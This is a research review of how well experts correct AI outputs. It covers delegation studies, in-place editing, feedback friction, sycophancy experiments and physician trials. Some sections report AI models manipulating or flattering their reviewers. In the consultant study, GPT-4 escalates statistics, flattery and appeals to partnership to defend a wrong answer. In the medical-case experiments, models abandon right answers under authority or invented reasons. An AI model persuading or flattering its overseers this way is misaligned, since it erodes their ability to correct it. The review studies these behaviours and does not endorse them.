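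Delegation also did badly on graduate-level science, with one right answer out of 12. Those questions required people to consider several pieces of evidence together, and the raters lacked specialist knowledge. On some questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was high for every part and it delegated nothing, but its final answer was wrong.

In a modified version of the method, which used Gemini, Shi's team had the model state the overall goal and explain how each part related to it. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. These comparisons are also observational.

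One reason may be that raters had little left to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. In another case, raters had to choose the better of two replies to a user. Gemini split this task into smaller questions, with suggested answers that led raters towards the wrong reply. All three assisted raters chose that reply, while all three unassisted raters had chosen the other one.

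An expert reviewing a long report section by section could run into the same problem. Every section may be accurate even though the report answers the wrong question or leaves out the main risk, so someone still has to judge the report as a whole.

### Fact-checking, where combining people and models worked

The clearest gains have come from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 study by Rishub Jain and colleagues, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, people alone 80.6%, and the two combined 89.3%, according to Xu and colleagues. This complementarity removed about one in eight of the AI's errors. Jain also directed the two larger studies from 2026, so their disappointing results did not come from sceptics of the approach.

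Shi and colleagues report that people in Jain's study relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its answer.

Factual questions also produced one of the larger gains in Shi's own study. Sonnet was right on 81.2% of them and unassisted raters on 80.4%. The best router raised accuracy to 86.2%, about half the improvement possible with perfect routing. With Gemini, which was right 89.2% of the time, the best router gained less than half a point. Combining people and models worked when the two were about equally accurate, but added almost nothing when the model was nine points ahead.

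Facts may suit this approach because people can check them without already knowing the answer, as long as they have a reliable source and can understand it. The same might be true of the figures in a company brief or the citations in a legal memo, but probably not of whether an investment is wise.

It is hard to hide the model's conclusions from a reviewer who is editing the draft that contains them. Someone could instead choose a few important claims, give an expert only the sources behind them, ask what those sources show, and compare the answers with the draft. This would take longer than reading the draft, so it makes most sense for claims where an error would do serious harm.

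## Whether the model takes up the correction

Reviewers who edit a draft directly can be sure that their corrections reach the final output. If they comment instead, they depend on a model to revise the text, and it can fail even when the comment is sound. *In-Place Feedback* (revised 2026) describes three ways this happens: the model may damage parts of the draft that were right, ignore the comment and repeat the mistake, or fix the faulty passage but make errors in what follows from it.

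Suppose a model drafts a business plan that assumes an interest rate of 5%, and the reviewer says it should be 7%. The revision might still use 5%, state 7% but give the wrong monthly repayments, or use 7% but introduce a mistake in the sales forecast. If each figure in the plan counts separately, the unchanged interest rate and the wrong repayments lower the correction rate, *c*, and the mistake in the forecast lowers the preservation rate, *p*.

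Models can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong comment. Recent experiments have found both mistakes, sometimes in the same model.

### Editing the faulty passage

*In-Place Feedback* proposes that reviewers edit the model's response directly. They correct the faulty passage and delete whatever depends on it, so the model continues from text that no longer contains the mistake. In an ordinary conversation, the model's context still includes the old draft and all the earlier comments.

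The researchers compared the two methods on mathematics, science, coding and logic problems, using GPT-5-mini in place of the expert. GPT-5-mini had the right answer, and it pointed out the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without revealing that answer. For in-place feedback, it also turned its comment into an edit. The table shows accuracy after nine turns of feedback for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MATH-hard of difficult mathematics problems.

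| | GPQA, Qwen | GPQA, Gemma | MATH-hard, Qwen | MATH-hard, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10.3% | 5.6% | 55.0% | 49.2% |
| Comments in a conversation | 46.0% | 27.0% | 86.2% | 82.8% |
| Edited text sent as a message | 61.1% | 51.6% | 85.8% | 84.6% |
| Edit in place | 69.1% | 53.2% | 92.8% | 87.6% |

The third row helps explain the gains. GPT-5-mini is stronger than either model it was correcting, so some of the improvement could come from the sentences it wrote into their answers. When the researchers sent the same kind of edited text as a new message and kept the old conversation, Qwen reached 61.1% on GPQA. This accounts for 15 of the 23 points by which editing in place beat commenting, and removing the old conversation accounts for the other 8. On MATH-hard, sending Qwen the edited text as a message did not help, and the whole gain came from continuing in place.

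These figures are cumulative, which seems to mean that a question counts as solved once the model has answered it correctly. If so, they would not show whether a later revision changed a right answer to a wrong one.

To measure such damage, the researchers used logic puzzles in which the model fills in a grid, such as who lives in each house and what they drink. They compared each response with the next, using three measures:

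- The correctness-preserving ratio is the share of right cells that are still right in the next response.
- The feedback acceptance ratio is the share of cells named in the feedback that the model then corrects.
- The correction-through-reasoning ratio is the share of wrong cells that the feedback did not name but the model corrects anyway.

When feedback came as comments in a conversation, the models kept more than 90% of correct cells from one response to the next. But they accepted less of the feedback as the conversation went on, and eventually corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong cells not covered by the feedback. Editing in place led the models to make more unprompted corrections throughout and to accept more feedback in later turns.

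If a model keeps 90% of the correct content when it revises, a report with 200 correct statements would have 20 new errors after a single round of comments. The reviewer would have to reread the whole report to find them.

Models preserved right answers better when they kept the full conversation history than when it was deleted. But with the full history, two of the three were worse at correcting errors that the feedback had not named. The researchers suspect that a long history leads models to copy what they wrote before. A reviewer who starts a new conversation for each round may therefore get more errors corrected but also lose more right answers.

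The team also tried the method with 15 people who had each written at least one scientific paper in English. The participants refined a model's summaries of papers they knew well, using comments, edits in place, or both. They rated editing in place above commenting on all five questions, with the largest difference in fatigue. Some complained that after a comment the model changed passages they had not mentioned or undid edits they had already accepted. But editing in place was little help to people who could see a problem but did not know how to fix it. Participants rated using both highest, and described restructuring the text with comments before polishing the details by hand.

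Those ratings of the summaries came only from the people who had done the revising. In the benchmark tests, the feedback was automated, and the editing program made an appropriate edit only 41% of the time on MATH-hard when the team checked its work with Gemma. Human experts might get better results with the method. The largest models the team tested had 70 billion parameters, and the much stronger commercial models may follow comments better. Most commercial providers don't let users edit a response and have the model continue from it.

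### Good feedback that models failed to use

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models with near-ideal feedback. The five models included Llama 4 Maverick and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of which reasoned at length before answering. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error, with access to the right answer, a full solution where one existed, and the history of earlier attempts. The model then tried again, up to ten times.

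The explanations helped. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, Maverick reached 73.3%, about 27 points more than with feedback that only marked the answer wrong. But improvement slowed sharply after two to four attempts. Jiang and colleagues estimated how accurate each model would have been if it had used all the good feedback. Even the best models finished 15% to 25% below that estimate on the AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA.

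On multiple-choice questions with four options, models often went back to the same one or two options, even though they could have found the right answer by the fourth attempt just by never repeating a wrong one.

Jiang's team had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten attempts. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Most of the rest involved poor feedback. The researchers then looked for a cause and ruled out four candidates:

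- Confidence: models that were surer of their first answer were no less likely to improve.
- Familiarity: models did not consistently do better or worse on subjects with many Wikipedia page views, a rough guide to how often they had appeared in training.
- Complexity: the number of reasoning steps a problem needed had little to do with whether a model stayed wrong.
- Unusually difficult questions: different models got stuck on different ones.

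Making the models' answers more random helped little on its own. Generating 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried worked better, though accuracy still fell short of the ceiling.

Some of this "resistance" may be an inability to make the correction. The feedback never revealed the final answer, and a filter masked it if it slipped through, so a model could accept that a step was wrong and still be unable to do it correctly. Something similar probably happened in the programming experiment, where GPT-4 Turbo often failed to fix hard programs after graduate students had pointed out errors.

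Reviewers can often supply the answer as well as the criticism, and newer models seem to use such comments well. For example, Gemini 3 Flash fixed nearly all the planted errors in the study of revisions made with and without user feedback. Friction is probably worst when the reviewer points out an error but leaves the model to work out the correction.

The experiment cannot show whether feedback damages good work, because only wrong answers received any. The preservation rate was 100% by design.

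### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

A correction can also fail because the model's reply persuades the reviewer to drop it. Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues studied this in conversations between Boston Consulting Group consultants and GPT-4. The consultants asked about a clothing-brand case like the one in the 758-consultant experiment, designed so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong.

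Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that GPT-4's replies escalated in three steps when consultants questioned its recommendation. The replies first added more statistics to support the original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, they became apologetic and flattering and offered assurances of more effort, but kept the same conclusion. After that, they used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly appeals to partnership. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that some replies contained so much unrequested data and analysis that they could overwhelm a consultant's own judgement.

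Accounts of the study give two different sample sizes. Walsh reports 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, while Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) reports a study of 244. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a newsletter from Skills4Good AI, which sells AI training, describes the 244 as consultants who used AI and counts 132 validation attempts.

Most likely, 244 consultants used GPT-4 on the case and 72 of them challenged it. The total of 4,339 prompts supports this, since 244 people would have written about 18 each, which is plausible for a task that took around half an hour, while 72 people would have written about 60 each. The figure of 244 also fits the earlier experiment, in which 373 consultants worked on the brand case and roughly two thirds of them had GPT-4. If so, about 70% of the consultants with GPT-4 never challenged it, which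 may have done more harm than its replies to those who did.

These accounts describe GPT-4's tactics in detail but do not report how often it changed its recommendation, or how often a consultant gave up a sound objection because of its reply. Consultants also chose whether to challenge it, so comparing those who did with those who didn't would not isolate the effect of its arguments.

The commentator Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 is a 2023 model, that the case may not have a correct answer, and that a model asked to validate its answer will naturally argue for it, as a person would. The second objection is the weakest, because 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI in the earlier experiment reached the intended answer. The third is stronger, because many of the consultants' challenges asked for clarification or justification, which invites the model to give more reasons for its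 answer. A reviewer who quotes the interview that contradicts the recommendation gives the model specific evidence to address.

A persuasive model could also be useful. If GPT-4's first answer in the brand case had been right, the same arguments might have stopped a mistaken consultant from making it worse. Persuasion of this kind lowers *c* and raises *p*, but the brand case could show only the drop in *c* because GPT-4's first answer was wrong.

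The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate models criticise the output. Either would give the reviewer evidence independent of the disputed conversation.

### Giving way to a mistaken reviewer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In expert review, it means that the model drops a right answer because the reviewer objects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this "regressive sycophancy", and uses "progressive sycophancy" for when a model switches from a wrong answer to a right one after an objection.

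Tests need to measure both whether a model resists wrong corrections and whether it accepts right ones, since a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on the first and be useless to a reviewer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that every model it tested lost accuracy when users suggested wrong answers, but it did not test whether the same models accepted right ones.

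Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 multiple-choice medical cases. They told the models which answer a physician had chosen, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In one condition, they also claimed that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases and the model wrong in all nine. The table shows how often a right suggestion corrected an answer the model would otherwise have got wrong, and how often a wrong suggestion led it to miss a case it would otherwise have got right.

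| Model | Errors corrected, no record given | Right answers lost, no record given | Errors corrected, perfect record claimed | Right answers lost, perfect record claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 3.1% | 59.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 29.9% | 3.1% | 32.5% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.2% | 1.6% | 69.5% | 11.1% |

Despite the paper's title, models that were told nothing about the physician's record more often kept a wrong answer than gave up a right one. They lost at most about 3% of their right answers, but failed to correct 68% to 77% of their errors even after being told the right answer. Claiming that the physician had a perfect record about doubled the number of errors Claude corrected, but multiplied the number of right answers it lost by seven. That trade-off is worthwhile if the physician really is nearly always right, but the models had no way to check.

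The physician's status also affected Claude's accuracy. Compared with no suggestion, overall accuracy was 4.2 points lower when a medical student gave the right answer and 8.8 points higher when a specialist gave the same answer. A junior reviewer who has spotted a real error may therefore find it harder to get the model to fix it.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which tested only GPT-4o, comes closer to review by comment. After the model answered, a physician told it that it was wrong and named another answer, with or without reasons. The reasons for right answers came from the explanations supplied with the cases. GPT-4o had written the reasons for wrong answers after being told that those answers were correct.

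Without reasons, GPT-4o corrected 19.6% of its errors and lost 1.2% of its right answers. With reasons, it corrected 93.5% and lost 31.2%. Saying that the physician had authority, without giving reasons, raised the rates only to 28.3% and 3.8%.

A good reviewer should give reasons, so it is troubling that invented reasons worked so often. They may have worked unusually well on GPT-4o because it had written them. But stronger models have a similar weakness. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* found that some of the best performers, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable to wrong suggestions when another model had written a justification for them.

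Several reviewers who agree on a wrong answer can also mislead a model more than one reviewer does. GPT-4o abandoned 1.4% of its right answers when a single physician named a wrong answer without giving reasons, and 22% when three physicians agreed on the wrong answer. Adding a claim that clinical guidelines supported the original answer cut that rate to 0.7%, although GPT-4o never saw the guidelines.

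The model's stated confidence was little help in spotting these mistakes. In high-risk cases where the prompt specified 95% confidence in the evidence and a perfect record for the physician, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 91.5 out of 100 when its final answer was wrong and 92.0 when it was right.

### Challenges that contain no information

Reviewers sometimes express doubt without suggesting an answer. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested the effect of such doubt on four small open models. After the model answered each multiple-choice question, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could write a reply before giving its final answer.

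The effect depended on how long the model's reply could be. With at most 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its errors on a general knowledge test and abandoned 8% of its right answers. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its errors and abandoned 14% of its right answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The shorter limit had mostly prevented the model from finding its own mistakes.

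Lee applies the same break-even rule to challenging a model as to human review. On a set of science questions, OLMo-2 7B had a break-even accuracy of 74% and already answered 77% correctly. Challenging it lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, as the rule predicts, although a loss that small could be due to chance.

*Not One Belief* (2026) is less favourable, finding that empty challenges lead models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. Differences in the models or in how much they could write might explain the disagreement. Relying on "Are you sure?" as a form of review would be unwise without testing it on the model in question.

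A polite reply is also poor evidence that the model has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B began 80% of its replies on the general knowledge test by conceding to the user, but it abandoned only 20% of its right answers and corrected only 34% of its wrong ones. GPT-4 likewise apologized to the consultants but repeated its recommendation. Reviewers need to check the revised draft rather than rely on what the model writes about it.

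### How one model can do both

The same model can be both stubborn and sycophantic, rejecting a student's sound correction but accepting a specialist's mistaken one, because its response depends on more than whether the comment is right. GPT-4o accepted comments much more often when they included reasons, whether or not the reasons were true. Claude Sonnet 5's response depended partly on the physician's supposed rank. In Jiang's experiment, models may have failed to use true comments because they couldn't work out the answer.

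Making a model less willing to change its answers does not necessarily help. Lee altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B in a test where it had to answer without reasoning first. The rate at which it abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but its correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy did not improve. When models could reason first, Lee found no sign that the same internal signal predicted both abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones, so it may be possible to reduce one without the other.

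The effect on the final output can be worked out from two pairs of rates. Let *s* be the share of wrong drafts to which the reviewer soundly objects, and *u* the share of those objections that lead to a right revision. Let *f* be the share of right drafts to which the reviewer wrongly objects, and *y* the share of those objections to which the model gives way. Then

*c* = *su* and *p* = 1 − *fy*.

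If reviewers edit drafts themselves and know the right answer whenever their objection is sound, *u* and *y* are both 1. Suppose a reviewer raises sound objections to half of all wrong drafts and wrongly objects to 10% of right ones. The table compares direct edits with comments to a model that responds as GPT-4o did in the experiment with reasons. The last two columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

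| How the reviewer corrects | *c* | *p* | Break-even accuracy | Drafts 90% right | Drafts 98% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 0.50 | 0.90 | 83% | −4.0 | −8.8 |
| Comment with reasons | 0.47 | 0.97 | 94% | +1.9 | −2.1 |
| Comment without reasons | 0.10 | 0.999 | 99% | +0.9 | +0.1 |

Commenting works better than editing here because the model filters the reviewer's objections, accepting nearly all the sound ones that come with reasons and rejecting more than two thirds of the unsound ones. When drafts are already 98% right, the model still accepts too many bad changes, and this reviewer does the least harm by giving no reasons.

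A more reliable reviewer would reverse the order. A reviewer who never objected to a correct draft would improve the output most by editing it directly, because every comment the model rejected would be a lost correction. The table also assumes that each draft is a single answer. In a long document, a model may damage other passages while acting on a sound comment, which would lower *p* even if the reviewer made no mistakes.

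## How the arrangement of the workflow changes the result: trials with physicians

The arrangement of the work may matter as much as anyone's ability if the same reviewer can improve a draft by commenting on it and spoil it by editing it. Trials with physicians test this well because several used similar cases and models but arranged the work differently. In most of them, physicians wrote their own answers with a model's help rather than editing a finished draft. Comparing their answers with those the model gave alone still shows how much of the model's ability reached the final output.

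### Optional access to GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps.

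Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with only their usual resources, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% and scored 16 points above the physicians with usual resources (interval 2 to 30). Emanuel and his co-authors cited this trial as evidence that physicians make good AI worse.

Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting explains the gap. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, and they gave the model each case together with all the questions. The physicians had no training in prompting, and more than half used language models less than once a month or never. A physician who asked only about one puzzling symptom would have received a much less complete answer than the one that scored 92%.

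The physicians may also have seen good answers and rejected them, or the scoring may have favoured the model. In a later trial with the same scoring scheme, the final diagnosis and next steps together accounted for only 4 of the 19 points. Most of the rest were for written evidence for and against each diagnosis. A model fills in every box, while a busy physician who has recognised the disease may not write down the evidence against the alternatives. The estimate for the AI alone is also imprecise, because it comes from only three attempts at each of the six cases.

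### The same arrangement with management decisions

Goh's next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), kept the optional chatbot but changed the task. It asked 92 physicians what they would do for the patients in five cases, giving them new information in stages. Such decisions often have no single right answer. A 2 cm lump in the lung might call for an immediate biopsy in a patient who is unlikely to come back, but only repeat scans in one who does not have long to live.

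Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those with usual resources scored 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

Some of the gain came from thoroughness. The graders gave credit for good suggestions but did not deduct points for bad ones, so longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length cut the gain from 6.5 points to 3.7, though it remained statistically significant. Physicians using GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but adjusting for time changed the gain little. Ratings of potential harm were similar in the two groups.

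The two trials conflict less than their headlines suggest. The confidence interval in the diagnosis trial runs up to 8 points, so it includes a gain as large as the one on management decisions. The researchers designed the diagnosis trial to detect an 8-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

### A system built for collaboration

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the six cases and scoring scheme from the disappointing diagnosis trial but replaced the ordinary chatbot with a version of GPT-4 that followed a long set of instructions. The clinician and the model each analysed the case. The system then produced a table showing where they agreed and differed, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and invited the clinician to discuss it.

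The 70 clinicians worked in one of two orders. In the AI-first group, they saw the model's analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second group, they answered with their usual resources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could then revise. The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using only the usual resources. The AI alone averaged 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), which was not significantly different from either group's average.

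The 75% comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, so the rise to 82% combines the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look. No group took a second look without AI, which would have helped separate the two. After these clinicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement on the earlier trial, since unassisted physicians and the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. Their explanation is plausible, but the trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT. A facilitator also showed every participant how to paste in the whole case, and the participants had more experience with AI than those in 2023. The demonstration might have helped more than the table of agreements and differences, which the model failed to produce in 10% of the AI-second cases.

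### When every physician sees the model's answer

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, removed prompting altogether. Their 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed up to ten difficult cases. The 53 randomly assigned to use AI answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could change their answer. After seeing the suggestion, they included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for participants without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

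Poor prompting cannot explain that 20-point shortfall. In 178 cases, the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. If they had been reviewing GPT-5's suggestions as drafts, they would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one 93 times.

They seem to have resisted bad advice better. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appear to include answers on which GPT-5 agreed with the participant, in which case the figure understates how often a wrong suggestion misled someone.

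The table compares the trials by how much of the AI's lead over unassisted physicians disappeared when physicians had its help. A value of 0% would mean that the AI did not help them, and 100% that they matched the AI alone.

| Trial | Arrangement | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 | Optional GPT-4 chat | 74 | 76 | 92 | 11% |
| Management, 2025 | Optional GPT-4 chat | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 91% |
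| Diagnosis, 2026 | Custom GPT-4, AI second | 75 | 82 | 87 | 58% |
| Diagnosis, 2026 | Custom GPT-4, AI first | 75 | 85 | 87 | 83% |
| Kidney disease, 2026 | Fixed GPT-5 suggestion after own answer | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 | 51% |

The shares are rough. The 2024 row uses medians, while the other rows use averages or percentages of cases. The kidney trial counted correct diagnoses, while the other trials scored written reasoning. The interval for the 2024 trial also includes a gain of 8 points, which would have been close to half of the AI's lead.

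Even so, judging by the table, the arrangement matters but does not alone decide the outcome. On the same six cases, physicians seem to have benefited from far more of GPT-4's ability with the custom system than with an optional chat. But the lowest and highest shares both came from optional chat. On management decisions, the AI was only 8 points ahead of unassisted physicians, so they had a much smaller gap to close.

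No arrangement in the table produced complementarity, which would need a share above 100%. Matching the AI alone counts only as augmentation, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that assisted physicians matched it. In the management trial, for example, the interval for assisted physicians compared with the AI alone runs from 9 points worse to 7 points better.

These figures also overstate the AI's diagnostic ability, because clinicians had already examined the patients and picked out the relevant facts before the model saw a case. Partly for this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without physicians.

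### Whether the physician or the model should go first

The collaboration trial did not establish that the AI-first order was better. After adjustment, the difference between its 85% and the other order's 82% was 3.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The planned sample could detect a difference of 10 points, so a smaller advantage for either order remains possible.

AI-first clinicians did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. The difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several secondary comparisons. The test also seems to have treated answers from the same clinician as independent, which makes chance differences look more convincing. Final accuracy was also about the same in either order in the dermatology experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues.

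The usual argument for letting the person answer first is that it protects their independent judgement. Trainee general practitioners in Germany who were interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) typically formed their own view and then used a model to check it. One described being inspired by the model but not persuaded.

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion protects judgement only if people put effort into the first answer. In the kidney trial, participants who knew a suggestion was coming were right 25.4% of the time before they saw it, while the group without AI was right 37.2% of the time. Chance or differences in experience could explain the gap, but some participants may have saved their effort for the second attempt. Their accuracy rose 32 percentage points from their first answers and ended 20 points above the other group's, which is the fairer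 estimate of the gain.

The model can also anchor on the clinician's answers. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case before considering those answers, but in the AI-second group it received the case and the answers together. They checked 58 analyses and found that the model's list contained all three of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the clinician's answers and in 3% when it had not.

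The instruction evidently did not keep the second opinion independent. The physician could still answer first, but it would be more reliable to give the model the case in a separate conversation, without the physician's answer, and bring the two answers together afterwards.

### Explanations and forced pauses

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explanations help people decide when to trust an AI that is about as accurate as they are. People and AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not add to that gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

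Language models can give much fuller explanations than those earlier systems. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis without an explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or its step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

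Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The gains from seeing a single diagnosis (5.0 points) or a list (2.5 points) could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses do not fit that explanation well, because seeing GPT-4's reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting its errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, they followed it about 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 25% to 31% if they saw only its diagnosis.

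Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. On cases where the format didn't affect whether its answer was right, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. But that comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

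The list of five diagnoses had a clearer drawback, because radiologists who saw it adopted GPT-4's top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. Ranking the diagnoses and giving reasons may have made the first one look carefully chosen over the others. In the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, online raters who saw a model's two most likely answers also often adopted wrong ones.

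Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such measures, which they called cognitive forcing functions. People had to wait for the recommendation, ask for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. These measures reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people liked the most effective ones least.

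Newer evidence is mixed. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that forcing functions may worsen automation bias in some settings and that physicians can tire of alerts. The collaboration and kidney trials both used one kind of forcing function, making some physicians answer first, but neither tested a pause by itself. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* proposes adding a group whose members stop and reconsider without a model. Such a group would show how much of the benefit comes from slowing down.

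### Trials with real patients

Written cases leave out much of a physician's work, such as deciding what to ask, but simulated consultations include some of it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations when they used the AI and 65% when they did not.

Two recent tests with real patients, one in Kenya and one in Nigeria, reverse the usual roles in expert review. A health worker writes the plan, a model comments on it, and the health worker decides what to change. The Kenyan test took place in a network of clinics that had built such a tool into its medical records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as a safety net that identifies possible errors. It reads clinicians'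 notes as they work and shows a green, yellow or red signal, so they do not have to prompt it.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without a decision support tool that used GPT-4o. Ranji cited this trial against the case for autonomous AI. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned to detect a halving of failures, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

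With the tool, clinical officers more often recorded a diagnosis and treatment plan that a panel of family physicians judged appropriate. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the tool's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. But clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the panel thought their response unjustified in 72%.

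Requiring clinicians to follow every alert would also carry risk. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Reviewers found harmful advice in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Clinicians changed only 38% of notes overall, so harmful advice reached the final notes more often than one would expect if they were filtering it. But clinicians who had the system's advice also removed all the risk from 118 notes that had originally contained some.

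The Nigerian study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), measured this filtering directly. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had 21 community health workers at two clinics write a plan for each patient, read a model's comments and revise the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

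The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and nearly always said that the model had helped. The physicians saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by less than a percentage point. Laboratory results supported the physicians' assessment. The model's comments led health workers to order 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, and each set of extra tests detected one case.

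Academic physicians who read only the records of a selected group of 59 patients found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the originals, while the physicians who had met those patients saw no significant change. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, since much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. But the Kenyan panel also judged diagnoses and plans from records, so some of the improvement it saw could reflect better record-keeping rather than better care.

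Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify whether each recommendation would bring the plan closer to the physician's own. About 53% would have done so, and 35% would have moved it further away. By the researchers' counts, health workers were only slightly more likely to follow the helpful recommendations (37%) than the unhelpful ones (34%).

To test whether the model had lacked information, the researchers also gave it the physician's description of each patient in place of the health worker's. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have made the plan less like the physician's. Some of those may have been good ideas that the physician had missed. If most were not, changing when or how the health workers saw the advice would have helped little unless it also helped them recognise which recommendations to ignore.
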